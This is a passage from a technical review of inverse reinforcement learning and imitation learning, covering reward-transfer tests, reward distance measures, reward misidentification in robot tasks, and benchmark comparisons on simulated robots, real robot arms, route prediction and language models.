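On Ant, TRIRL kept about 70% of its training score after retraining, while AIRL kept 17%. AIRL had imitated the demonstrator less well to begin with, which could explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because on Hopper AIRL trained the better policy but its reward was much less useful for training a new one. AIRL's better training result on Hopper also contradicts Diwan and colleagues' statement that TRIRL had the best training performance. A reward can also be reusable without being good, as with NEAR.

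TRIRL and AIRL both scored higher when retraining on the disabled Ant than on the healthy one. A damaged body is unlikely to make running easier, so the normalised scores probably aren't comparable between the two environments. The results under Martian gravity, where TRIRL's score fell to 0.30, are a better indication of how well the reward transfers.

TRIRL's features also give it an advantage in the comparison. Diwan and colleagues tested a version whose reward is linear in learned features, and they describe building such features from quantities chosen for the task, such as a robot's velocity and torso height. Choosing those quantities builds in some knowledge of what the reward should depend on, and the table doesn't separate the effect of the features from that of the algorithm. This version also imitated less well than the standard one, which scored 1.00 on Ant, 1.05 on HalfCheetah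 and 0.81 on Hopper. AIRL similarly imitated less well with a state-only reward.

Maximum-entropy IRL can also learn a reusable reward. Ni and colleagues' retraining scores for it were higher than TRIRL's on Ant and HalfCheetah, although they used different experts and a different training algorithm.

Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical guarantees don't fully apply to neural networks, and that the classifier's estimates can be wrong when data are limited. A trust region that is too loose can prevent convergence, and one that is too tight can make training prohibitively slow. TRIRL also can't distinguish between rewards that explain the demonstrations equally well.

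### Comparing rewards without training a policy

Judging a reward by training a policy on it takes a lot of compute and can mislead. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* that a good reward looks bad if reinforcement learning fails, and that a flawed one can look good if the agent exploits its flaws in a way that happens to score well.

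If the true reward is known, one can compare the two functions directly. A simple correlation won't do, because shaping changes the numbers without changing the best policy. Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which Adam Gleave and others introduced in 2021, first converts each reward R to a standard form:

C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

Here S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. Any shaping term cancels except for a constant. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping, scale and a constant, and 1 for exact opposites.

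In the two rooms, a reward of 1 for being in B and a reward of 0.9 for arriving in B have the same standard form, 0.9 for a step that ends in B, minus 0.45. Their distance is 0, as it should be. A reward of 0.9 for pressing left becomes 0.9 for pressing left, minus 0.45. Its distance from the true reward depends on the transitions:

| Transitions used | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original rooms, where left leads to B | 1 | 0 |
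| Every button paired equally often with every destination | 0 | 0.71 |
| Swapped exits, where left leads to A | −1 | 1 |

A distance measured in the training environment therefore does not cover steps that are possible only in a new environment. Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) considers only transitions that can occur under known dynamics. This avoids penalising a reward for impossible steps, but the experimenter has to use the new environment's dynamics to test transfer. *STARC* (2023) generalises both measures and has stronger theoretical guarantees.

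Estimation errors can also break the invariance. Wang and colleagues computed STARC distances from the true reward on HalfCheetah. A shaped copy of the true reward should in theory have a distance of 0, but its estimated distance was 0.67, larger than the 0.25 for a reward with a small bonus for an irrelevant goal.

These distances all need the true reward, so they are useful for testing methods on benchmarks but not for checking a reward in practice. Wang and colleagues' own measure, PPAC, needs only pairs of better and worse trajectories. It clones the policy behind the worse ones and estimates the expert's action values Q from the better ones. It then repeatedly changes the clone by

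new π(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) × exp(Q(s,a)/α)

which shifts probability towards the actions that the expert would value most. A smaller α makes each shift larger. The result is a series of policies that should run from worst to best. The candidate reward ranks the same policies by their returns, and PPAC is the rank correlation between the two orders.

On HalfCheetah, PPAC was 0.99 for the true reward and its shaped copy, 0.75 with a small irrelevant bonus, 0.52 with a large one, and −0.93 for a random reward. Every reward except the random one got a perfect score on an earlier measure that compares only pairs.

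The changes to the clone don't always improve it, although Wang and colleagues state that each one does. Suppose an agent can stop and take 5 points, or go on to a choice between 10 points and nothing. The expert goes on and gets 10. A clone that goes on half the time but then chooses correctly only 1% of the time gets 2.55 on average. With α = 10, the update makes it go on 62% of the time and choose correctly 2.7% of the time, so its average falls to 2.05. The policies in Wang and colleagues' experiments did improve steadily. The researchers warn that a high PPAC is evidence for a reward only in situations that the trajectories cover.

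### Accurate rankings, bad policies

Limited coverage matters most once a policy starts to maximise the learned reward, because the policy then moves towards the states where that reward is highest, including states where it is wrong. Tien, He and colleagues studied this problem with simulated robot arms in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). One cause is causal confusion, in which a model relies on features that only correlate with what it is meant to predict. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion when it affects a learned reward.

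Tien and colleagues added noise to a good policy, much as D-REX does, and compared the resulting trajectories by their true returns. They trained reward networks with T-REX's loss on 52,326 pairs and tested them on new pairs. They then trained one policy on each learned reward and another on the true reward:

| Task | New pairs ranked correctly | Success: policy from learned reward | Success: policy from true reward | Learned return of the two policies |
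|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for a target | 97% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The last column shows that each learned reward gave a higher return to the policy that failed than to the one that succeeded. Better reinforcement learning would therefore not have helped.

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. High speeds coincided with slightly higher rewards in the training data, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. When the arm spun fast enough, the speed term exceeded the rest of the reward. In the feeding task, nearly every recorded spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward reducing the signed difference in position instead of the distance, which encouraged the robot to carry the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's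 head.

Removing irrelevant inputs improved reaching almost in proportion to the number removed. It didn't help with feeding, because the spoon's position is relevant and the reward network misused it. Removing a relevant input, the food, from the reward network made the robot bring an empty spoon to the mouth, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that input, so its absence was a problem only for learning the reward.

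Accuracy on new pairs did not reliably predict which rewards would work. Some networks with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%. EPIC could also mislead. Rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from perfect labels when EPIC was measured on the training data, but further from it when EPIC was measured on the states that the new policies reached. The plots that Brown and colleagues used to check T-REX's extrapolation have a similar limitation, since they cover only trajectories already recorded.

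As a remedy, Tien and colleagues tried penalising the policy for leaving the training data, but performance got worse because the agent learned to exploit the penalty too. They consider it more promising to collect new comparisons as the policy learns, but explored this only briefly.

### What would settle the question

A convincing experiment would give every reward-learning method the same recordings and inputs, so that none benefits from hand-picked features. It would then freeze each learned reward and use it to train new policies in the original environment and in several changed ones. Some changes, such as reversing the motors, should make the demonstrator's actions useless. Repeating the reward learning and the policy training would show how much the results depend on chance.

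Each environment also needs three comparison policies. The first, trained on the true reward with the same algorithm, shows what performance is achievable. This comparison seems important given Arnob's result of 1,089. The second, trained on a constant reward, shows how much of the performance comes from staying upright. The third should imitate the demonstrator's states directly in the new environment, as Viano and colleagues' learner does. If it performs as well as the policy trained on the learned reward, that reward adds little for anyone who still has the demonstrations.

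When a new policy trained on a learned reward fails, Tien and colleagues' check can find the cause. It compares the failed policy's return under the learned reward with that of a policy trained on the true reward. If the failed policy's return is higher, the learned reward is wrong. If it is lower, reinforcement learning failed to find behaviour that earns a higher learned reward.

A learned reward would pass if policies trained on it scored nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward under most of the changes, and clearly better than both other comparison policies. If those policies failed but the learned reward still gave them higher returns, even where retraining in the original environment had worked, the reward would be a reusable description of that environment rather than of the task. No experiment so far includes all of these comparisons.

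## What comparisons on simulated robots show

Scores for policies trained alongside the reward are useful evidence of how well a method imitates the expert, but they also depend on the choice of expert, the amount of training and dozens of settings.

### GAIL against cloning and earlier methods

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* supported adversarial imitation with experiments comparing GAIL with behavioural cloning and two earlier kinds of IRL whose rewards are weighted sums of given features. Feature expectation matching (FEM) limits the length of the weight vector, as Abbeel and Ng did, while game-theoretic apprenticeship learning (GTAL) uses nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Ho and Ermon trained an expert for each task on the benchmark's own reward and recorded 4 to 25 trajectories, or 80 to 240 for Humanoid. All four methods used the same policy network architecture, and the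 three that interact with the environment got the same number of steps.

| Task | Trajectories | Cloning | FEM | GTAL | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 502 | 870 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,384 | 3,331 | 3,459 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| Walker2d | 4 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
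| Walker2d | 25 | 1,599 | 4,368 | 4,688 | 6,832 | 6,717 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Ant | 25 | 3,236 | −5,122 | −3,271 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 5,192 | 5,146 | 10,362 | 9,575 |

GAIL clearly outperformed the earlier IRL methods on HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, but on Hopper, FEM matched the expert with just four trajectories. FEM and GTAL scored just over 5,000 on Humanoid, which is what a robot earns in bonuses for staying upright for a full episode, so those policies may have done little more than stand.

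GAIL's lead over cloning depends on how much data cloning received. After thinning, 25 trajectories contain about 1,250 state-action pairs, little more than the 1,000 in one complete episode. Cloning's scores on HalfCheetah and Hopper rose steeply between 4 and 25 trajectories. The 2016 results therefore show that GAIL performs much better than cloning on sparse recordings, but they don't show that cloning needs dozens of full demonstrations.

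GAIL trained for 25 million simulation steps on most of these tasks and 75 million on Humanoid. Ho and Ermon note that their experts needed a comparable number to learn from the true reward. Each locomotion score comes from a single training run. Behavioural cloning on Walker2d scored 5,947 with 11 trajectories but 1,264 with 18, a drop more likely due to chance than to the extra data.

### More than 500,000 trained agents

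Orsini and colleagues tested which parts of an adversarial method matter. They wrote one program whose settings cover most published variants, and used it to train more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks. Five are the locomotion tasks. In the other five, a simulated five-fingered hand turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. Trained agents supplied demonstrations for all eight environments. Human operators supplied a second set for the door and the hammer, and each of these sets counts as a separate task. Each task had 11 demonstrations, with only every 20th state-action pair kept.

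The team drew 12,083 random combinations of settings per task, then dropped the clearly bad options and drew another 25,334. They judged an option, such as PPO, by the 95th-percentile score of all the agents that used it, which is roughly what a researcher could expect from the best of 13 random tries. Varying all the settings at once guards against conclusions that hold for only one combination. Each agent's score is an average over all of training, so it favours fast learners.

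The choice of reward formula mattered less than side effects such as a bonus for survival. With demonstrations from trained agents and with absorbing states, ln D − ln(1 − D) worked best in every environment and ln D was only slightly worse. GAIL's −ln(1 − D) did worse on Humanoid and the pen task. Without absorbing states, −ln(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas on tasks where good behaviour makes episodes longer. That advantage disappeared with absorbing states, so much of it came from the survival bonus rather than imitation.

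Input normalisation, which rescales each observation to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, often affected results more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm. It helped a lot in some environments and hurt in others, and no version was best in all of them.

Regularisers keep the discriminator from becoming too accurate. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the output can change with the input, worked best overall. Dropout and weight decay, two standard tools from supervised learning, did about as well as the gradient penalty designed for adversarial training. On Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant, agents could achieve excellent results without a regulariser. This contradicts a 2020 study by Lionel Blondé and others, which used a single configuration and concluded that off-policy methods need a gradient penalty. The likely reason is that, without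 a regulariser, the discriminator works best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. The reward formula that Chirra and colleagues found was also sensitive to the regulariser.

Off-policy algorithms, which reuse old experience, needed far less interaction with the environment than PPO, and the three that Orsini and colleagues tried performed about equally well. Mixing demonstrations into the policy's training data helped only slightly and sometimes hurt performance. On Humanoid, even one demonstrated transition for every 256 of the agent's own made results significantly worse. Work on hybrid inverse reinforcement learning, however, found that mixing in demonstrations helped on four locomotion tasks, so the benefit probably depends on the rest of the algorithm.

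Scores varied widely between settings, even within the same family of methods. In the first round of draws, 90% of the settings for Humanoid reached at most 6% of the expert's score, while the best reached 102%.

### Human and synthetic demonstrations

Orsini and colleagues mainly warn that the best design choices depend on where the demonstrations come from. With human demonstrations, −ln(1 − D) became the best reward formula. The discriminator worked better when it was smaller, learned more slowly, had stronger regularisation and did not see the demonstrator's actions. Tuning a method on synthetic demonstrations would have led to the wrong choice on most of these points.

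Unlike trained agents, human demonstrators pause to think, so the same state can lead to either inaction or the next movement, and their actions may depend on more than the current state. They also weren't pursuing exactly the benchmark's reward. In the door task, the reward is highest when the door is fully open, but a person may stop slightly earlier.

Only two environments had human data, however, and in those recordings the operators could end an episode when they considered the task finished, while the learner always had to act for 200 steps. The learner may therefore have been unable to match the demonstrations exactly. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this favours −ln(1 − D), because the Jensen-Shannon divergence puts a finite penalty on any mismatch, while the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence can become infinite. If they are right, part of the difference comes from the recording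 procedure and would appear with any demonstrator who could stop early.

The human data also make "expert score" a doubtful unit for measuring learners. On the hammering task, people averaged 3,071, compared with 12,794 for the trained agent, and some of their attempts probably failed. The best learner scored more than five times the human average, but it was the best of more than 25,000 tries and may have benefited from extra steps after a person would have stopped.

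### Rewards that need no learning

Some recent methods compute a reward directly from the distance between the learner's states and the demonstrator's. Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to pair up the states of the two trajectories. If c(i,j) is the distance between the learner's state i and the demonstrator's state j, and μ(i,j) is the share of weight that the cheapest plan moves between them, the reward for state i is

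r(i) = −Σ_j c(i,j) μ(i,j)

In *Is Optimal Transport Necessary for Inverse Reinforcement Learning?*, Dong, Omori and Ross (2025) tested two simpler rewards. The minimum-distance reward is minus the distance from the learner's current state to the nearest demonstrated state, regardless of when that state occurred. Segment matching divides the demonstration into as many consecutive pieces as the learner's trajectory has steps, and measures the distance from the current state to the piece for that step. If both trajectories are equally long, this is the distance between their states at the same step.

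Suppose a demonstrator spends two steps in room A and two in room B, and the distance between the rooms is 1. The total rewards for three learners are:

| Learner's rooms | Minimum distance | Optimal transport | Segment matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, A, B | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| A, A, A, A | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |

The minimum-distance reward gives the demonstrator and a robot that never leaves A the same score. Optimal transport scores them differently, but it doesn't account for the order of states. Still, across 32 benchmarks and three reinforcement learning algorithms, Dong and colleagues found that the two simpler rewards, minimum distance and segment matching, matched or beat optimal transport. They also take less computation. For trajectories of 1,000 steps, optimal transport requires computing a million distances, while segment matching requires 1,000.

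Some features of the benchmarks may explain why such a crude reward can work. On locomotion tasks, the state includes forward velocity, so a robot can stay close to the expert's states only by running at about the expert's speed. Another 23 benchmarks are fixed datasets, where the offline algorithm already keeps the policy near recorded behaviour. The main comparison includes cloning and the true reward but no constant reward, which would have shown how much the distance information contributed.

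The learned rewards also benefited somewhat from the true reward, because each dataset's single demonstration was the trajectory with the highest true return. A user without the true reward could not identify that trajectory. The comparison with optimal transport is still fair, since Dong and colleagues gave every method the same demonstration and kept nearly all the settings that the optimal-transport researchers had recommended. They also ran each experiment ten times.

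### Following a recorded motion

Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026) provide *LocoMuJoCo*, a benchmark with 16 more realistic bodies, including nine humanoid robots, and recordings of human movement adapted to each humanoid. Several of them also developed LS-IQ. They point out that return and episode length indicate how long a policy survives, not how closely it follows the recording, so the benchmark also measures the distance between the policy's motion and the recorded one in three ways. The Euclidean measure compares the two motions at the same moments. Dynamic time warping first stretches or compresses time to align them best, so it doesn't penalise a correct movement that comes late. The Fréchet distance is the largest deviation after such an alignment.

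One experiment compared GAIL with a hand-written tracking reward, in the style of a 2018 method called DeepMimic, on a simulated Unitree H1 humanoid. At each step, the tracking reward is higher the closer the robot is to the recorded pose for that moment, much like segment matching. Over 12 recordings and five runs of each, the tracking reward led to about twice GAIL's return, and the median error in joint positions was about 1.8 times as large with GAIL as with the tracking reward.

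This result shows that a learned reward is unnecessary when the goal is to reproduce a particular motion and the recording supplies a target for every step. It is weaker evidence against GAIL in general, because the error measures compare joint and body positions, which the tracking reward directly trains the policy to match. Al-Hafez and colleagues also used the same settings file for both methods, although the results of Orsini and colleagues suggest that a discriminator needs its own settings.

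In another LocoMuJoCo experiment, PPO reached a return of about 1,530 on the tracking reward, compared with 1,260 for SAC and 1,080 for TD3, two off-policy algorithms. Episodes lasted 900 to 925 steps with all three, so comparing episode lengths alone would not have revealed the difference. Orsini and colleagues had found PPO by far the slowest to learn, but simulated practice now takes little time. The benchmark runs at up to 730,000 steps per second on one consumer graphics card, and at that speed the 25 million steps that GAIL used in 2016 would take about 34 seconds to simulate.

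### Recent scores

The first seven rows of the table come from Yang and colleagues, who tested every method on Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant. Their method, LWAIL, learns from states alone, without the demonstrator's actions, as does DIFO. WDAIL is an earlier adversarial method that uses the Wasserstein distance. SuperMimic, from LocoMuJoCo, learns a model of the environment and uses it to train a policy on a tracking reward.

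| Method | Tasks | Demonstrations | Environment steps | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LWAIL | 4 locomotion tasks | 1, states only | 1 million | 5 | 93% of expert |
| DIFO | same | 1, states only | 1 million | 5 | 87% |
| WDAIL | same | 1 | 1 million | 5 | 85% |
| Discriminator-Actor-Critic | same | 1, states only | 1 million | 5 | 77% |
| IQ-Learn | same | 1 | 1 million | 5 | 24% |
| Cloning | same | 1 | none | 5 | 4% |
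| GAIL | same | 1 | 1 million | 5 | 2% |
| Simple distance rewards | 23 fixed datasets | 1 | none | 10 | equal to or better than optimal transport |
| SuperMimic | 40 motion clips, 2 robots | 40, one policy for all | 153 million | 3 | 78% and 67% of the maximum tracking reward |

PIRO, the method of Chen and colleagues, also scored close to or above its demonstrators. So several current methods can reach or approach an expert's score on these tasks, some from a single demonstration.

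The low scores in the table are harder to trust. GAIL reached 2%, while a version that isn't given the actions, and so has less information, reached 36%. Cloning scored 4% with one demonstration, although Li, Xu and colleagues had shown that regularised cloning can nearly match the expert with one. Yang and colleagues also copied the results for LS-IQ and another method from the original papers because they couldn't run or reproduce them. There may also be a copying error, because the entry for Ant without noise in a separate test of LWAIL is 80.56 ± 13.09, exactly the figures that the main comparison gives for another method, DiffAIL.

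### Why scores from different papers don't compare

GAIL has been a baseline for ten years, and its reported scores vary widely, as the next table shows in percentages of the expert's score. The 2021 column covers adversarial methods in general, not just GAIL. It gives the final score that one in 20 settings exceeded, after the team had removed the worst options.

| Task | Ho and Ermon, 2016 | Orsini and colleagues, 2021 | Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Yang and colleagues, 2026 |
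|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 101% | 120% | 97% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | 101% | 111% | 11% | 0% |
| Walker2d | 73% | 101% | 75% | 2% |
| Ant | 75% | 99% | 17% | −2% |
| Humanoid | 107% | 87% | 9% | – |

Differences in the amount of practice and in tuning explain part of the variation, since researchers usually spend more effort tuning their own method than a baseline. Orsini and colleagues found differences within one family of methods that are large enough to produce most of the gaps in these tables.

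The experts also differ between comparisons. A HalfCheetah score of 4,463 matches the 2016 expert but is only about half the 2021 expert's score and just over a third of the 2025 expert's. On Hopper, 120% of the 2021 expert's score is about 3,350 points, less than the 3,536 points that count as 97% in the 2025 comparison. A Humanoid that only stands for a full episode gets 52% of the 2016 expert's score and 91% of the 2025 expert's.

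Scores above 100% are a different problem, because a perfect imitator would score the same as the demonstrator. A policy that scores higher is doing something else. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, DiffAIL reached 125% of the expert's score on Walker2d, and this counts as a success in the average across tasks.

Most experts also learned from the same reward that the benchmark uses for scoring. So, as many of the methods assume, they are nearly optimal under a reward that depends on what the learner can observe. A good score here doesn't show how well a method learns from a person whose goals differ from the benchmark's reward.

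Researchers often use the hidden reward for tuning too. If they try 13 random settings, there is about an even chance that at least one is among the best 5%, but they need the hidden reward to know which one. Someone with only demonstrations might have to pick a setting blindly, and in the first round of draws on Humanoid, a blind pick would usually have scored near zero.

Finally, papers summarise repeated runs differently. The D-REX results are for the best of three policies, chosen by true score. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Reporting only the best run also hides failures, which can be extreme. In LocoMuJoCo, a few runs ended with errors 50 to 500 times the typical one, so Al-Hafez and colleagues reported medians.

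### Imitation is not reward recovery

Together, the comparisons are fairly strong evidence that a learner that can practise in the environment can match an expert on simulated locomotion with very few demonstrations, and often without seeing the expert's actions. They are much weaker evidence about which theory of imitation is best, because the handling of absorbing states, normalisation and tuning can affect results more than the differences between theories do.

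Comparisons on simulated robots provide almost no evidence that a method has recovered the demonstrator's reward. A distance reward contains no guess about the demonstrator's goal. For example, if the demonstrator crosses between the two rooms at every step, segment matching gives its highest total to crossing at every step, which returns 4.74, rather than to staying in B, which returns 9. When such a reward is competitive with more elaborate methods, an expert-level score isn't evidence that any of them has inferred the goal.

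Features that help a method recover a reward can lower its imitation scores. Orsini and colleagues found that AIRL's shaping term made little difference and that its use of the policy's own probabilities significantly hurt performance. They note that Fu and colleagues introduced these features to make the reward transferable, which the experiment didn't measure. Retraining and transfer tests are more relevant to whether a method has recovered a reward, and TRIRL's rewards did better than AIRL's on them. The T-REX and D-REX scores are also more relevant, because those methods freeze the reward too.

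### A fair test of imitation

A fair comparison would give every method the same recordings, policy network, reinforcement learning algorithm and number of steps, except where a method requires something different. It would include complete and thinned recordings from both people and trained agents, and the learner could end an episode whenever the demonstrator could. All methods would handle absorbing states correctly.

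Each method would get the same number of tuning trials. Researchers would choose its settings on one group of tasks and test them unchanged on another. Alternatively, they could choose settings on the test tasks by how closely the policy matches held-out demonstrations, which doesn't require the true reward.

The baselines would include cloning with regularisation, a constant reward, segment matching and training on the true reward. If a learned reward did no better than segment matching with the same algorithm, learning it would not have helped imitation on that task.

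Researchers would report every run, with the median and spread, and give raw returns alongside the expert's. They would also measure how much the policy's behaviour differs from the demonstrator's, so that a robot doesn't count as a better imitator just because it runs faster than its demonstrator.

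## Results outside simulated control tasks

Researchers can score a method against the true reward in simulation, but they have no such reward for a person choosing a route or writing an answer. They instead judge the method by a substitute, such as whether a robot finishes the task or whether a predicted route matches the one a driver took.

### Physical robots

*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) used adversarial imitation to teach real robot arms three tasks: pushing a block past a line, picking up a block and placing it past a line, and putting a mug on a plate. People operated the arms to record 10 demonstrations of each block task and 15 of the mug task. The learner received small camera images and readings from the arm's joints, but not the operators' actions.

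Their method, MPAIL2, compresses each observation into a list of numbers, z, and learns a world model that predicts the next list, z′, from z and an action. It trains a reward r(z, z′) to increase

average r over demonstrated transitions − average r over the robot's own transitions

with a penalty that stops r from changing too steeply. Before each action, a planner tries 512 sequences of seven actions in the world model and favours those with the highest predicted return. All of these parts start untrained and learn while the robot practises.

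The table gives success rates in percent over 50 trials per task, spread across three training runs. Where two numbers appear, the first is for the best checkpoint and the second for the last. Cloning used a diffusion policy. RLPD, a reinforcement learning method, also had the demonstrators' actions and a reward that people supplied, either as a formula or as labels during training.

| Task | MPAIL2 | MPAIL2 without the planner | Cloning | RLPD |
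|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 100, 62 | 64, 34 | 94 | 0 |
| Picking and placing | 82, 68 | 16, 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Mug on plate | 55, 35 | 4, 2 | 34 | 0 |
| Pushing, with one fixed camera only | 63, 59 | 29, 26 | 26 | 0 |

For pushing, a tracking system measured whether the block crossed the line. For picking and placing, the researchers labelled each stage by hand after training, and counted a placement as successful if the mug rested stably on the plate. Picking and placing took less than 40 minutes to learn, including practice, resets and computation, but not the tests needed to find the best saved version. A user who skipped those tests would get the last version, which did worse than cloning at pushing and about the same at picking and placing.

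MPAIL2's clearest advantage over cloning was that it learned to recover from mistakes. When the cloned policy missed the block, it often continued the movement with an empty gripper. MPAIL2 did the same at first, but after about ten minutes of practice it began going back to try again. RLPD's scores of zero are less informative, because its earlier successes on real robots relied on pretrained image networks, which Han and colleagues did not let any method use.

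It is less clear that the robot learned what the demonstrators wanted. Han and colleagues measured the correlation between the average reward of each pushing episode and the block's final distance from the goal. The correlation was strong, but reward networks with random weights produced correlations of similar size, and training only made the sign consistently correct. Random networks can produce such correlations because almost any function of the camera image changes with the block's position.

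In another test, a robot trained to place the block on one side had to learn to place it on the other. Its best success rate was 94%, compared with 53% for a robot that started from scratch. Keeping only the image encoder and world model worked about as well as keeping everything, so the benefit seems to come from the learned dynamics rather than the old reward.

### People's choice of routes

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) applied maximum-entropy methods to far more data than the 2008 taxi study used. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, they inferred rewards for a worldwide road network of about 200 million states from 110 million recorded trips.

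For route planning, a learned reward has a practical advantage over a policy because the same road rewards apply to trips with different destinations, while a policy for driving to the station doesn't help someone going to the airport. The program can compute the rewards once, store them, and find the best route for each request with an ordinary search. Each test trip therefore uses a frozen reward, often for a new destination.

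The maximum-entropy model considers every possible route, which is slow on a large network. The new method, RHIP, considers all options only over the next H road segments and assumes the driver takes the best route after that. With no limit on H, it is the maximum-entropy model, and with H = 0 it is a maximum-margin method. With H = 10, RHIP gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than the maximum-entropy model. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may also compare nearby options carefully and estimate the rest.

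A prediction counted as correct only if the best route under the learned reward matched the driven route exactly. The baseline was a hand-tuned formula that added penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads to the expected travel time. For cars worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. For two-wheelers in nine cities, they rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, or about 24%. The average overlap between predicted and driven car routes improved less, from 69% to 72%.

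A richer reward mattered more than the choice of algorithm. For cars in the nine cities, the hand-tuned formula matched 42.7% of trips and RHIP with a linear reward matched 45.5%. Adding a neural network and a separate adjustment for every road segment to the reward raised RHIP's match rate to 50.3%. With the same reward, the ordinary maximum-entropy method reached 50.1%.

These results show that the reward predicts behaviour, but not that it describes drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road with an open gate as private. The model learned a large positive reward for that road, which corrected for the map's error and isn't evidence that drivers especially liked the road. The recorded drivers were also using a navigation app, so some of their choices may reflect its suggestions. Rewards learned in one region also predicted routes less well in others.

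### Text as a demonstration

For a language model, the state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. Supervised fine-tuning maximises the probability of each token in an expert's text, so it is behavioural cloning.

Text generation is easier than robotics in that its dynamics are known. A robot has to learn what its actions do, but adding a token always gives the old text plus that token. IQ-Learn's reward, Q(s,a) − γV(s′), depends on the next state, which is therefore available without trial and error or a world model. The set of tokens is also finite, so V can be computed exactly from the language model's outputs. The expert and the learner also face the same dynamics.

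Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this to rewrite IQ-Learn as an extension of fine-tuning:

minimise E_demo[ −log π(a|s) + λ (log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s′))² ]

The first term is the fine-tuning loss. The expression inside the brackets is the reward implied by the policy, and squaring it penalises large rewards. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning. On the smallest model tested, an update took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for ordinary fine-tuning.

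Success here means matching reference texts or answering correctly. On English-to-German translation, fine-tuning scored 32.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. IQ-Learn scored 34.6 with the λ that did best on separate development data. Wulfmeier and colleagues also found small gains in summarization and school mathematics, and more varied outputs.

Also training on the model's own text gave a translation score of 34.5, which was no improvement. The proposed explanation is that a language model can't delete a token it has generated, so it can't learn to return to the expert's path after a mistake. In a toy problem that tested this idea, training on its own output raised the learner's success rate by more than 11% when it could undo a wrong move, but the difference was within the margin of error when it couldn't.

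The implied reward's rank correlation with the quality measure was 0.64 for summaries and 0.43 for translation, but only 0.17 for correct answers in mathematics. The same formula gave correlations near zero for a fine-tuned model, but that comparison is weak. Fine-tuning trains only the differences between the model's outputs for different tokens, and the formula also depends on their overall level.

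### Learning to reason from answers

Experts often publish an answer without the reasoning behind it. Fine-tuning on such data teaches a model to answer directly. Using maximum likelihood to train the model to reason first would require adding up the answer's probability over every possible chain of reasoning, which is infeasible.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) instead used an adversarial imitation method called RARO. The policy writes out its reasoning and then its answer. A critic compares this answer with the expert's and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or calls a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 for picking correctly, and the policy gets 1 when the critic picks the policy's answer. Both get a fixed reward for a tie. One language model plays both roles.

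The tie option addresses a known weakness of adversarial rewards. Once the policy's answers are as good as the expert's, a critic that must choose between them can only guess, so the policy's reward becomes random. The critic receives 0.55 for calling a tie, which was the best of three values tested. Guessing gives it only 0.5 on average, so it does better by calling a tie, and the policy then gets a steady reward.

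Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks: Countdown, where the model combines four whole numbers to make 24; DeepMath, a set of harder mathematics problems; and writing poems. The first four rows show the percentage of correct answers, and the last two show how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's. The last column gives the results of reinforcement learning with a program that checks answers.

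| Task and model size | Before training | Fine-tuning | RARO | With answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.4 | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poems, 1.5 billion | 0.0 | 2.3 | 7.8 | – |
| Poems, 7 billion | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |

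The mathematics results are more reliable because the answers are either right or wrong, while the poetry results depend on another language model's subjective judgments.

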